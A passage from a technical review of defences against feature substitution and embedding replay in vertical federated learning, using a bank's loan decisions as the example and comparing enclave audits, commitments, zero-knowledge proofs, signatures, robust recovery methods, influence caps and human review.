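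A rejected request counts as a failure in these figures, so many replayed embeddings must have passed a joint check. The comparison gives no detection rate and no results without the detector, so the number of replays the detector caught is unknown. A replay may have failed because the detector rejected it or because the honest party's features outweighed it. None of the other studies reports a detection rate for exact replay either.

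### The cost of false alarms

In most of the *VTarbel* experiments, the label party sets the detector's threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from training. About 5% of honest training samples exceed this threshold, and a similar share of honest applicants would too if they resemble the training sample.

A bank that scores 10,000 applicants would therefore get about 500 false alarms. If the company substituted features for 10 of the applicants and the detector caught all of them, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. This problem doesn't appear in the tests against VeFIT because half of their requests were attacks, a far higher rate than a company selling occasional approvals would produce.

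The bank can tighten the threshold, but the detector soon rejects many honest samples too. One experiment in *VTarbel* lowered the threshold to the 30th percentile, at which the detector would reject about 70% of the honest training samples. The attack still succeeded 29% of the time, even though it had not adjusted to the stricter threshold.

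## Can the receiver verify that the features belong to the sample?

The bank can ask for evidence of where the numbers it receives came from, instead of judging the numbers themselves. A provenance check tests whether the company used the record it holds for this applicant and processed it with the agreed bottom model. This is difficult because the bank is not allowed to see the record. *SoK* (Korneev and Ramon, 2024), a review of verifiable federated learning between organisations, points out that a cheating party is easy to detect when its data are public and much harder to detect when the data must stay private.

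### Three guarantees

To trust an embedding v for applicant *u*, the bank needs three guarantees:

- **Computation:** the agreed bottom model f_a produced v.
- **Record:** the model's input was x_a(u), the data the company recorded under *u*'s ID.
- **Truth:** that record was correct.

An exact replay breaks only the record guarantee. The company sends f_a(x_a(w)), which the agreed model computed from customer *w*'s true record, so a check that covers only the computation accepts every replay. The generation attack and the amplified average also break the computation guarantee, because the bottom model did not produce those vectors from any customer's record.

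The company can also commit the fraud earlier, by copying *w*'s portfolio into *u*'s file before anyone fixes the file's contents. The later prediction then uses the agreed model and the recorded data, and only the truth guarantee fails. When the parties fix the records therefore matters as much as the check.

### How VeFIA audits predictions

Huang and colleagues designed VeFIA (Vertical Federated Inference Auditing) to check a feature party's embeddings while the system is in use. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is an isolated area of the company's own machine whose program the company cannot alter and the bank can verify remotely. An audit has six steps:

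1. Before the parties match IDs, the enclave computes a hash of the company's dataset. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The enclave encrypts it so that the company cannot replace it.
2. During training, the company divides its bottom model. The first layer will run in the enclave and the remaining layers at the coordinator.
3. After training, the bank secretly sends the enclave the IDs of some samples with known labels. The bank checks that the predictions are accurate enough, and the enclave stores a hash of the model's weights.
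4. At prediction time, the bank sends the company the IDs of N applicants. The company computes their embeddings on its ordinary hardware, where it is free to cheat.
5. Meanwhile, the bank picks a random share W of the same IDs and sends them secretly to the enclave. The enclave loads the records and the model, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. If they match, it runs the first layer, and the coordinator completes the computation.
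6. The bank compares the two embeddings for each audited ID. A difference means that the company tampered with its answer.

The division of the model is a compromise between speed and privacy. Enclaves can be six or seven times slower than ordinary execution, and the one in these tests had at most 128 MB of protected memory. The coordinator is fast, but it must not see the company's raw data and might reconstruct it from the first layer's output. Huang and colleagues therefore train the model with added noise that hides the raw features. This made reconstructions 73% less similar to the originals on average and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

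### Does the hash cover the sample's ID?

If the company swaps only the embedding it sends, an audit of that request exposes the swap, because the enclave still loads the applicant's own record. But the company controls its own disk and could file *w*'s portfolio under *u*'s ID. The ordinary hardware and the enclave would then both read the wrong record and produce matching embeddings, so only the data hash could reveal the swap.

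Whether it would do so is unclear. Huang and colleagues write that the enclave hashes "the dataset" and later compares the data it loads with the stored value. They never state that a hash covers the sample's ID, and their description fits at least three designs:

- **One hash of the whole table, including the IDs.** Any swap changes the hash. However, the enclave has to read the entire table to check one applicant, and the largest dataset in the tests has 4.9 million records.
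- **One hash per record, covering only the features.** The swap passes, because *w*'s portfolio is unaltered and its hash is among the stored ones.
- **One hash per record, covering the features and the ID.** The swap fails, provided the enclave looks up the hash for the ID that the bank requested.

As published, VeFIA protects against a company that replays embeddings from its ordinary hardware. It has not been shown to protect against one that also rearranges its files, because the experiments tested only the noise-based attack, VeFIT.

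Including the customer's account number in the hashed record fixes this. The enclave can then derive the sample's ID from that number and stop if it differs from the ID that the bank sent.

VeFIA gives only indirect support for the guarantee that the features are true. Huang and colleagues argue that the company gains little by falsifying data before hashing it, because it does not yet know which samples the bank will use for training and which for prediction. Widespread falsification would also lower the model's accuracy, which would lead the bank to refuse to collaborate. This argument works against mass tampering, but one false portfolio among thousands would not noticeably affect accuracy. An accomplice can also tell the company in advance that he plans to apply for a loan.

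Portfolios also change after the first hash, so a live system has to accept updates. Each update gives the company another chance to enter a false record, unless somebody else confirms the new data.

### What the detection figures mean

VeFIA reports that it detects tampering with 99.99% probability once the company tampers with more than 5.4% of the requests. The table shows the results behind that figure. The audit rate is the share of requests that the enclave and coordinator can process in the time the ordinary hardware takes to process all of them. The last two columns give the share of requests the company must tamper with for the detection probability to reach 99.99%.

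| Dataset | Requests | Audit rate | Requests audited | Needed, by formula | Needed, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 21,969 | 34.4% | about 7,560 | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Card fraud | 170,589 | 39.6% | about 67,550 | 0.011% | 0.010% |
| Medical images | 17,687 | 0.42% | about 74 | 11.7% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 0.35% | about 52 | 16.2% | 11.2% |

The 5.4% figure is the average of the last column, and it describes none of the four systems well. On the financial data, the audit detects far rarer tampering. On images, it would detect tampering at a 5.4% rate only about 98% of the time for the medical images and 95% for CIFAR-10.

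The measured thresholds are also too favourable. The formula is exact for random sampling, so a real system cannot consistently beat it. If the company tampers with 11.2% of the CIFAR-10 requests, 52 audits expose it about 99.8% of the time, and distinguishing that from 99.99% would take thousands of trials. The formula's thresholds average 7.0%.

Huang and colleagues report an overhead of 0.56%, which is the average difference in running time between the ordinary computation and the audit that runs in parallel with it. The difference is small because they chose the audit rate to make the two times equal. Auditing therefore adds little to the bank's wait for predictions, but the enclave and the coordinator still do a lot of extra work, which the 0.56% doesn't measure.

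Among the audited requests, VeFIA flagged every tampered embedding and no honest one, whereas the value checks in the same tests did little better than chance. An enclave and a graphics processor can round numbers differently, which could make honest embeddings disagree, but Huang and colleagues saw no false alarms from this. A bank worried about substitution could tolerate tiny differences anyway, because another customer's embedding will usually differ by much more than a rounding error.

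### How many requests must the bank audit?

Suppose the company tampers with a share K of the requests and the bank audits *n* of them at random. Each audit misses the tampering with probability 1 − K, so the chance of at least one detection is

P = 1 − (1 − K)^n

Solving for *n* gives

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − K)

For a detection probability of 99.99%, the bank needs 166 audits if K is 5.4% and about 9,200 if K is 0.1%.

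This formula allows the bank to pick the same request twice. Huang and colleagues use the exact formula for picking without repetition:

P = 1 − C(N − KN, n) / C(N, n)

Here N is the number of requests, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The two formulas differ noticeably only when the bank audits a large share of the requests. For 10,000 requests with 5.4% tampering, the exact formula gives 165 audits instead of 166. With 0.1% tampering (ten substituted applicants), it gives about 6,000 instead of 9,200.

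If the company substitutes features for only one applicant, the exact formula reduces to P = n/N, so the chance of detection equals the audit rate. The table shows how this chance grows with the number of substitutions in a large batch.

| Audit rate | 1 substitution | 10 substitutions | 100 substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 0.35% | 3.4% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 34.4% | 34.4% | 98.5% | over 99.99% |

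Random audits are good at exposing a company that cheats regularly, but a company that sells a single approval will probably go undetected. The bank would have to rely on deterrence to prevent such a sale. If an undetected sale earns the company 5,000 and the bank audits 5% of requests, cheating is profitable on average unless detection costs the company more than 95,000. Huang and colleagues mention that the bank can stop the predictions and reclaim its fees. Losing the contract might cost the company that much, but refunding the fees for a few queries would not.

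The bank can improve these odds by auditing selectively. An attacker who sells approvals profits only from applications that the bank approves, so the bank can ignore the rejections. If it approves a fifth of all applications and has the capacity to audit 5% of the total, it can audit a quarter of the approvals. It can also prioritize approvals where the company's embedding contradicts the bank's own records. Such a contradiction is weak evidence of fraud, but a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary audit, which an honest record will pass. VeFIA cannot select requests this way because it picks them before the predictions exist.

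For loans, the bank may not need to sample. In the bank-marketing test, VeFIA audited 34.4% of 21,969 requests in 1.68 seconds. At that rate, auditing all of them would take about five seconds. Auditing all 15,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test would take about 13 minutes, or a twentieth of a second each. These estimates are rough, partly because Huang and colleagues assumed a fixed communication cost of one second instead of measuring it. A lender that takes minutes or days to decide could wait that long, and a full audit would catch even a single substitution. Sampling makes more sense for card payments, where the decision can't wait.

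### What VeFIA takes for granted

VeFIA's guarantees depend on the coordinator not colluding with the company. A colluding coordinator could change the audit result to match the false embedding. Huang and colleagues exclude this case and suggest that a future version could compare results from several independent coordinators.

They also exclude side-channel attacks, which infer what an enclave is doing from traces such as its timing or memory access. This matters because random audits deter cheating only if the company cannot tell which requests the bank is auditing. If the enclave fetches individual records from the company's disk, the company may be able to see which ones it fetches. It could then answer the audited requests honestly and substitute features in the rest.

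The bank can avoid this problem by choosing the requests after it receives the embeddings, when the company can no longer change its answers. The audit then takes longer because the two computations no longer run in parallel, but a lender can usually wait.

Additional feature parties seem to be a minor problem. With three to nine of them, the audit took 5% longer on average than with one.

### Commitments made before the request

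A commitment is a short value that fixes some data without revealing them. The owner can later open it, which means proving what it contains, but cannot change the contents. For feature substitution, the company should commit to each customer's record together with the ID:

c_u = H(u, date, x_a(u), r_u)

H is a hash function and r_u is a random number that the company keeps secret. If r_u were left out of the hash, the bank could guess the record. For example, if the record consisted of ten yes-or-no attributes, the bank could hash all 1,024 possibilities and see which one matched.

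The company can combine its commitments in a Merkle tree instead of sending millions of them to the bank. It hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. The bank stores that value, and the company can later prove that a commitment belongs to a tree of a million records by supplying about 20 hashes. The date in each commitment prevents the company from using an old, more favourable record of the same customer.

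*A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) describes Cerebro, a joint machine learning system in which each party commits to its data at the start and a later check confirms that the data have not changed. According to the survey, this cannot fully prevent dishonest behaviour. One reason is that a party can commit to false data from the beginning.

It also matters who computes the hash at prediction time, because a company could report the correct hash for *u* while feeding *w*'s record into the model. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), which combines secure computation with trusted hardware modules, addresses the same problem for pre-approved model weights. A hash declared by the machine's owner is not enough in that setting, so the program that loads the data has to hash exactly the bytes it passes on.

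The bank would have to see the record to check a commitment by itself. The company therefore needs to show that its embedding matches the commitment without revealing the record. It can do this with an enclave or with either of two cryptographic methods that do not depend on a hardware manufacturer.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can show the bank that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The company would attach a proof to each embedding, and the bank would reject any embedding without a valid one. The bank would check every request instead of a sample.

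The protection depends on the exact statement. Suppose the company proves only that it ran the agreed model on some input and obtained v. A replay passes, because the statement is true of *w*'s record. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Artemis*, make a similar point about hidden models: a proof of correct inference is of little use on its own, because it does not establish which model the prover used. The proof has to include a commitment to the model. To stop substitution, it also has to include the commitment to the applicant's record. The company would then prove that it knows a record *x*, a random number *r* and model weights θ such that

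c_u = H(u, date, x, r)

c_f = H(θ)

v = f_θ(x)

where c_f is the commitment to the agreed model. The condition on c_u provides the record guarantee, and the other two provide the computation guarantee.

Existing systems often prove something narrower. *ZKPROV* (2025) addresses the provenance of the dataset behind a language model and leaves the correctness of computations to other systems. In *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (2025), Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues come closer to the loan example with a split learning system that adds proofs to the messages in both directions. They claim this guarantees every forward and backward calculation.

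The equation that their system actually proves does not support this claim:

W′ = W + K·U

The proof shows that the new parameters W′ equal the old parameters W plus an update weighted by K. This equation does not include the bottom model's layers, the input record or a sample ID, so a party could replay or invent an embedding and still produce a valid proof of the sum.

For comparison, Alaa and colleagues tested a blockchain that records the exchanged messages without proving anything about them. It added much less work, but it would store a false embedding just as it would a true one. The record could still help in a dispute, because the company couldn't deny what it had sent.

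Adding commitments to proofs has become much faster. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) found that committing to a model's weights by hashing took about as much work as the inference itself. By 2024, hashing could take up most of the proving time. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, recomputing the hash inside the proof made proving 3 to 18 times slower than proving the inference alone. Their Artemis method instead compares the committed data with the data in the proof by evaluating a polynomial. For the image model VGG, this cut proving time from 11.5 times to 1.1 times what it would be without a commitment. The table gives other overheads for the faster version of Artemis.

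| Model | Parameters | Memory to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 8,100 | 0.6 GB | 10 kB | 8 ms |
| Recommendation model | 764,300 | 6.3 GB | 6 kB | 6 ms |
| VGG-16 (images) | 15.2 million | 95 GB | 17 kB | 13 ms |
| Distilled GPT-2 (text) | 81.3 million | 679 GB | 15 kB | 14 ms |

These commitments cover only the model. Committing to a customer's record as well should add little computation, because a record with a few dozen features is tiny compared with the model's weights. In every case, verification takes the bank little computation, and the company does nearly all of the work.

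Recent work has concentrated on much larger models. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected reported proving speeds from different machines and settings. A proof for GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, took 22 seconds on a server without a graphics processor. A proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took about 13 minutes for one pass over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). One vendor claims to prove 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, but that figure comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

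*Beyond Training* (2026) rates zero-knowledge proofs of inference as "Requires R&D" and reports that none of the four vendors it examined offers them as a product. Its main objection is their cost for frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. That objection has little relevance to lending, where a bottom model can be very small. In VeFIA's tests on financial data, the bottom model had three layers and at most 31 input features.

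Huang and colleagues also reject zero-knowledge proofs, because the overhead would violate their goal of adding no delay. They cite systems that verify training updates in horizontal federated learning, not proofs for individual predictions, and they measured the overhead of neither. For a loan decision, a delay of several seconds would be acceptable. None of these works measured the overhead of proving a small bottom model's output together with a commitment to the sample's ID, but the figures for larger models suggest that it would be practical.

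### Why secure computation accepts false inputs

In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a joint result while keeping their inputs hidden from one another. The bank and the company could run the whole model this way, so that the bank would see only the prediction. The stronger protocols prevent a party from deviating during the computation, but they accept whatever input it chooses.

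The reason is the definition of security. *Information-Theoretically Secure Three-Party Computation with One Corrupted Party* (2012) compares a protocol with an imaginary trusted "genie" who collects everyone's inputs and returns the result. A protocol is secure if a cheating party can do no more harm than it could with the genie. But the company could also lie to the genie. If it submits *w*'s portfolio, the genie correctly computes the prediction for a nonexistent person with *u*'s bank records and *w*'s investments. Changing one's own input therefore does not violate the protocol.

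Some protocols check inputs. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, trusted modules prevent an input's owner from giving different values to the two computing parties, and they abort if the value lies outside its declared range. A replayed record passes both checks because both parties receive the same values and those values are within the range.

The bank needs authenticated inputs, meaning that the protocol accepts a record only if it matches an earlier commitment. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a framework that efficiently verifies inputs against short commitments and uses those commitments to link training, prediction and later audits cryptographically. If the commitment includes the sample's ID and the protocol checks it against the bank's request, the company can no longer substitute *w*'s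 record for *u*'s. However, as with a zero-knowledge proof, the company can still commit to a false record in the first place.

### Signatures from the original source

The bank needs somebody other than the company to vouch for a record as evidence that it is true. If a securities depository holds the customer's shares, it could digitally sign a statement containing her ID, the date and her holdings. The company could not move *w*'s holdings into *u*'s file, even before the first commitment, because it couldn't produce the depository's signature for the altered statement. An enclave, a zero-knowledge proof or a secure computation could then check the signature without showing the holdings to the bank.

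The signature has to cover the complete statement. If the depository signed each holding separately, the company could leave out the bad investments and submit only the good ones. The check also has to cover any calculation that turns the signed holdings into features, such as an average return, or the company could falsify the result.

A signature from the data's source adds assurance only when the data originate outside the company that supplies them. If a payment company supplies its own observations of how customers use their phones, it is the original source, and its signature would prove no more than its own commitment. An outside source can also make mistakes or collude with the company. But with an outside signature, a corrupt employee at the company would need an accomplice at the source, whereas with only a commitment he could alter the file before the company commits to it.

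## Can a prediction stay correct when one input has been substituted?

A bank that can't tell whether the company's embedding belongs to the applicant can still try to limit the damage. It can restrict how much any single embedding affects the prediction, or reconstruct the company's embedding from the other parties' data. Either defence also applies to genuine embeddings, so it can reduce accuracy even when nobody cheats.

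### Normalisation and dropout

Qiu and colleagues tested two simple changes to the model. Layer normalisation rescales each embedding *v* before the top model uses it:

v′ = (v − mean of v's numbers) / (standard deviation of v's numbers)

Standardization turns both (1, 5, 1, 5) and (10, 50, 10, 50) into (−1, 1, −1, 1), so amplifying an embedding has no effect. Every embedding with 16 numbers also ends up with length 4, so no party can gain influence by sending longer vectors.

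The attackers in this test saw the confidence scores and had tampered with training. On the bankruptcy data, normalisation cut the success rate of the generation attack from over 99% to 30% when the attacker held 10% of the features. On MNIST, it cut the rate from 85% to zero when the attacker held 30% of the features. Normalisation did not weaken the attacks when the attacker held more than half of the features. It fixes the length of an embedding but not the weights the top model gives it, so a party with informative features can still receive large weights.

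The zero on MNIST may also overstate the protection. Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to normalisation disrupting the generation attack's search for an embedding. They suggest that an attacker could get around this by preparing the embedding on a different model or by using a search that needs no gradients. They tested neither approach, and they do not report how much normalisation reduces accuracy.

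Normalisation should weaken an exact replay less than it weakens the generation attack. The stored embedding has an ordinary size, so after normalisation the top model receives the same input as it would for the earlier customer. Yet Qiu and colleagues report that the replay attack's success on MNIST dropped about as sharply as the generation attack's. Their replayed embeddings carried the noise pattern planted in training, which may explain part of the drop. Normalisation may also remove a real advantage of replay, if the records the model is most confident about tend to have longer embeddings. It would take a test with honest training and unaltered embeddings to show how much protection remains.

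Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero, so that the network relies less on any particular pattern. Qiu and colleagues added it to the top model, with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 and a feature share of 30%. Dropout did not stop replay on any dataset. Replay succeeded as often as before on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and facial expressions, and more often on the bankruptcy and advertising data when the dropout probability was 0.9. They suspect that heavy dropout weakens the honest party's features too. The generation attack almost failed on the image datasets, but the joint model's accuracy fell rapidly as the dropout probability rose.

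### How recovery works

Recovery methods exploit the fact that different parties' data about one person are related. Suppose three parties each send one number, and the honest numbers are always equal. The label party receives 2, 2 and 10, and looks for the single value x that fits best. If it minimises the sum of squared distances, it gets the average, 4.7, which the false number has pulled upwards. If it minimises the sum of plain distances,

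|x − 2| + |x − 2| + |x − 10|

it gets the median, 2. The answer would still be 2 if the false number were a million.

Real embeddings are related in more complicated ways, which an autoencoder can learn. Once trained, it can reproduce only combinations that resemble its training data. These combinations form a surface, called the feature subspace or manifold, inside the much larger space of all possible combinations. For a new sample, the label party searches this surface for the point *l* that minimises

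‖v_1 − l_1‖ + ... + ‖v_N − l_N‖

Here v_i is the embedding received from party *i*, and l_i is that party's part of the point on the surface. The top model then predicts from *l*, without the label party having to identify who cheated.

In a 2021 workshop paper, Liu, Xie and colleagues, in *RVFR*, built a whole training procedure around this search:

1. The label party trains each feature party's bottom model separately, so that a malicious party cannot affect the others.
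2. It trains an autoencoder on the recorded embeddings, allowing for a small share of corrupted samples.
3. It repairs every training sample with the search described above.
4. It trains the top model on the repaired embeddings.

A year later, *CoPur*, by Liu, Xie and colleagues, adapted the method to attacks at prediction time. CoPur also handles parties that send nothing and allows for an autoencoder that reproduces honest embeddings only approximately, but the autoencoder must be trained on uncorrupted data. Liu and colleagues had in mind sensors that all belong to the receiver, and they expect a malicious company to attack training as well. But a replay attacker does not need to corrupt the training data, so the assumption of clean training suits this attack well.

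### When recovery is guaranteed

Both papers prove that the search finds the true embeddings under certain conditions. Let *l* be the true point and *l′* any other point on the surface, and let d_i be the distance between their parts for party *i*. The honest parties sent their parts of *l*, so moving from *l* to *l′* adds the sum of their d_i to the total distance. For the corrupt parties, the move can save at most the sum of theirs. The true point therefore wins if

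sum of d_i over honest parties > sum of d_i over corrupt parties

for every *l′*. The size of the false embedding doesn't appear in this condition, so the guarantee holds for arbitrarily large corruptions.

The number of corrupt parties the method tolerates depends on how much the parties' data overlap. If all parties hold the same embedding, every d_i is equal and the method tolerates any number below half, for example up to four out of ten. With less overlap it tolerates fewer, possibly none. RVFR's theorem requires more than half of the parties to be honest. With two parties, both would have to be honest, so the theorem covers no attack.

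CoPur's proof also works if the condition holds only for the party that cheats. In the two-party case, that party can only be the company, since the bank knows that its own embedding is genuine. The condition still fails if two honest customers have identical bank embeddings but different company embeddings, because their d is zero for the bank and positive for the company. It can therefore hold only if the bank's embedding determines the company's. The bank could then work out the company's embedding by itself and would have no reason to buy it.

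With more parties, exact recovery is likewise guaranteed only if the honest embeddings together determine the attacker's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if two samples differ only in one party's embedding and the attacker corrupts that embedding, the receiver cannot recover the original.

A weaker theorem covers approximate recovery and bounds the error by a distance Δ. It requires that, for any two points more than Δ apart, the honest parties' differences exceed the corrupt parties' by a margin. If the label party also smooths the top model so that its prediction doesn't change within Δ, the prediction is guaranteed to match the one the model would make from the true embeddings. The attacker can still know small details that no other party knows, but the smoothed prediction can't depend on them.

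RVFR's guarantee also requires that the autoencoder has learned the right surface from partly corrupted training data. The paper proves this only for a linear surface, and only when few samples are corrupted. If the honest embeddings vary in ten independent directions, the proof covers corruption in at most about 0.7% of the samples.

### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested RVFR on NUS-WIDE. One party planted a backdoor during training and used it at prediction time. The table compares RVFR with an undefended system.

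| Feature parties | Backdoor success, undefended | Backdoor success, RVFR | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, RVFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.3% | 9.5% | 86.6% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 3.6% | 86.4% | 83.5% |

The test is closer to replay than it sounds, because the attacker tries to train its bottom model to give samples with the trigger embeddings like the target class's. The drop from 99% to under 10% with two parties is therefore mildly encouraging, particularly as the theorem gives no guarantee for that case. But RVFR also interferes with the backdoor during training, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the repair at prediction time. A replay attacker plants no backdoor, so only the repair would help against it.

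CoPur's tests isolate the effect of the repair, because the attack happens only at prediction time. The attacker could use the gradients of the whole model and send vectors of any size. The next table gives the share of samples classified correctly. "Projection" passes the received embeddings through an autoencoder without looking for the party whose embedding doesn't fit the others, much like taking the average in the example with three numbers.

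| Test | Undefended | Projection | CoPur |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE, one of four parties attacks | 4.5% | 81.3% | 83.7% |
| NUS-WIDE, another party also sends nothing | 4.2% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| ExtraSensory, one of ten parties attacks | 40.4% | 53.6% | 79.0% |
| ExtraSensory, no attack | 83.5% | 86.2% | 85.7% |

ExtraSensory contains phone and watch measurements, and the task is to tell whether the user is sitting. When nobody attacked, CoPur raised accuracy on this dataset by about two points. *Supplemental Material for CoPur* attributes the gain to the learned subspace, since projecting data onto a subspace can clean up small measurement noise. Each prediction took a few seconds on one graphics processor.

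These are good results, but the data suit the method unusually well. A phone's accelerometer, its gyroscope and a watch all record the same movements, and the samples come from a single user. The attacking party in the ExtraSensory rows holds only the time of day, which is probably a poor predictor of whether someone is sitting. CoPur also stayed accurate when three of the ten parties reversed and amplified their embeddings, but these three held the time of day, phone states such as battery level, and readings of light and temperature. When the party with the audio data joined the attack, accuracy dropped noticeably.

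### Why replay is harder to repair

Unlimited attacks tend to push embeddings far from the surface of honest combinations, where the search can easily correct them. A replayed embedding is normal by itself, so the search can correct it only if it doesn't fit the other parties' data on the applicant.

In the example with three numbers, if the third party's number is unrelated to the other two, an honest person could have 2, 2 and 10. That combination already lies on the surface, so the search returns it unchanged. If the third number can differ from the others by at most 3, the best fit is 2, 2 and 5. The search lowers the false number only to the highest value that the honest parties' data allow. If the true number was 1, the attacker still gains 4.

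With only two parties, the search can also replace the bank's genuine embedding and keep the company's false one. This can happen when the applicant and the earlier customer have similar embeddings at the bank but very different ones at the company, because the earlier customer's complete record may then be the nearest point on the surface. The bank can prevent this by holding its own embedding fixed and letting the search change only the company's.

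*RIP*, a later method that looks for anomalies in each participant's contribution, is motivated by a related criticism of CoPur, that it may not remove malicious influence close to the manifold. VFLIP, the voting detector by Cho and colleagues, leaves most honest inputs unchanged, but it does not repair a replay that escapes the vote. In the more recent *FILTER*, Hu, Chen and Wang also concentrate on backdoors and note that little work has gone into defending vertical systems against them. Recovery is also hard to extend to networks of linked records, such as payments between customers. According to Yang et al. in *RDC GVFL*, the links between embeddings make it difficult to learn a suitable subspace, so RVFR and CoPur cannot be applied directly.

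Recovering the correct prediction requires other inputs that overlap with the substituted one, and a bank would rather not pay for that overlap. Ye and colleagues' survey describes how methods for choosing features and parties aim to remove redundant information. To repair a false portfolio, a bank would have to do the opposite and buy similar data from several suppliers. With three suppliers of nearly the same data, this could work well because the two honest ones would outweigh the third, but the bank would pay roughly three times for the same information.

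### Predicting without the company

The bank can also train a second model on only its own features and compare that model's prediction with the joint one. If the two agree, any substitution has made no difference to the decision. If they disagree, the bank can use its own model's prediction instead.

However, as with the joint value checks, a disagreement may come from an honest applicant with an excellent portfolio. A bank that always fell back on its own model would have no reason to pay for the company's data.

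A more refined comparison examines what kind of change a party causes. *Malicious Agent Detection for Robust Multi-Agent Collaborative Perception* (2023) does this for agents that pool what they perceive. The receiver computes its combined features with and without one sender, and an autoencoder trained on the differences honest senders make has a high reconstruction error on unfamiliar ones. For a loan, a replayed portfolio would cause the same kind of change as any other excellent portfolio, so this comparison would help only when the change is unusual for an applicant with these bank records.

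The accuracy lost in a fallback depends on how much the missing party's data contributed. On ExtraSensory, the undefended model was 83.5% accurate with all ten parties and 84.2% without the audio data. Without both the audio and the phone's accelerometer data, it was 78.9% accurate. A bank that pays for a company's data presumably expects accuracy to fall without it, as it did when both sources were missing, though none of these experiments used financial records.

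The model also has to make predictions when an embedding is missing. *Robust Collaborative Inference with Vertically Split Data Over Dynamic Device Environments* (Ganguli, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) prepares a model for device failures by simulating them with dropout, and reports robust predictions even at extreme failure rates. The method deals with faults, which are easier to handle than fraud because the receiver can tell when an embedding is missing. It would still help a bank that had decided to ignore a suspicious embedding.

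A more radical choice is to use the company's data only in training. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, distinguishes training for joint prediction from training for isolated prediction, in which each party predicts alone. The bank would then send no requests about new applicants, so the company could not substitute anything. But the bank would also learn nothing about a new applicant's portfolio, which is mainly what it wanted to buy.

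### Limiting a party's influence

Between full trust and no trust, the bank can cap how far the company may move a prediction. Let z_own be the score from the bank's own model and z_joint the score from the joint model, both as log-odds. The bank uses

z = z_own + clip(z_joint − z_own, −c, c)

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range from −c to c with the nearest limit. This works with any top model, because it needs only two scores.

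The example from the discussion of value checks shows the drawback of a cap. In that example, each kind of company embedding is 50 times more likely under its own class than under the other. With a cap of *c*, the company can multiply the odds of approval by at most e^c. The last column of the table describes an honest applicant with a favourable embedding who narrowly misses approval because of the cap.

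| Largest change in the odds | Lowest own-data probability the company can turn into an approval | True approval probability of the honest applicant just below it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times (no cap) | 2% | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% | 83% |
| 5 times | 17% | 91% |
| 2 times | 33% | 96% |

With a cap of five, the company can no longer sell an approval to an applicant whom the bank's own records put at 10%. But the bank also rejects honest applicants at that level who have a favourable portfolio, and 85% of them belong to the "approve" class. Applicants above the limit remain open to substitution. The bank can halve the errors the cap causes by capping only changes towards approval, since a company that sells approvals gains nothing from a false warning.

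The nearest measured equivalent is a vote over random subsets of parties, which Liu and colleagues compared with CoPur. Each vote uses only some of the parties' embeddings, so no party can influence every vote. On NUS-WIDE, each vote used two of the four parties, so half of the possible pairs excluded the attacker. Accuracy under attack was 65.3%, compared with 4.5% without a defence. On ExtraSensory, with four of ten parties in each vote, it was 59.6%, though this varied widely between runs. Without an attack, voting lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Voting can't help when the only parties are a bank and one company, because each has one vote and any disagreement is a tie.

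### Sending disagreements to a person

Qiu and colleagues think it is difficult to know whether a joint prediction is correct without human intervention. But a loan officer who sees only the two scores would be no better able to tell than the model. The officer needs evidence from outside the system, such as an account statement from the applicant's broker. It should come directly from the broker, because an applicant who has paid for a false result might also forge a statement.

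Human review works well with a cap because the bank needs to review only the applications in which the cap changed the outcome. In the example, about 116 of 1,000 honest applicants with a 10% chance of belonging to the "approve" class, based on the bank's own data, have a favourable company embedding. With a cap of five and no review, the bank would reject all 116, although about 98 of them belong to the "approve" class. With review, it could still lend to those 98, but staff would have to check 116 files by hand. That may be a reasonable amount of work for mortgages. Card payments must be decided too quickly for review, so the bank has to choose between accepting the capped score and trusting the company.
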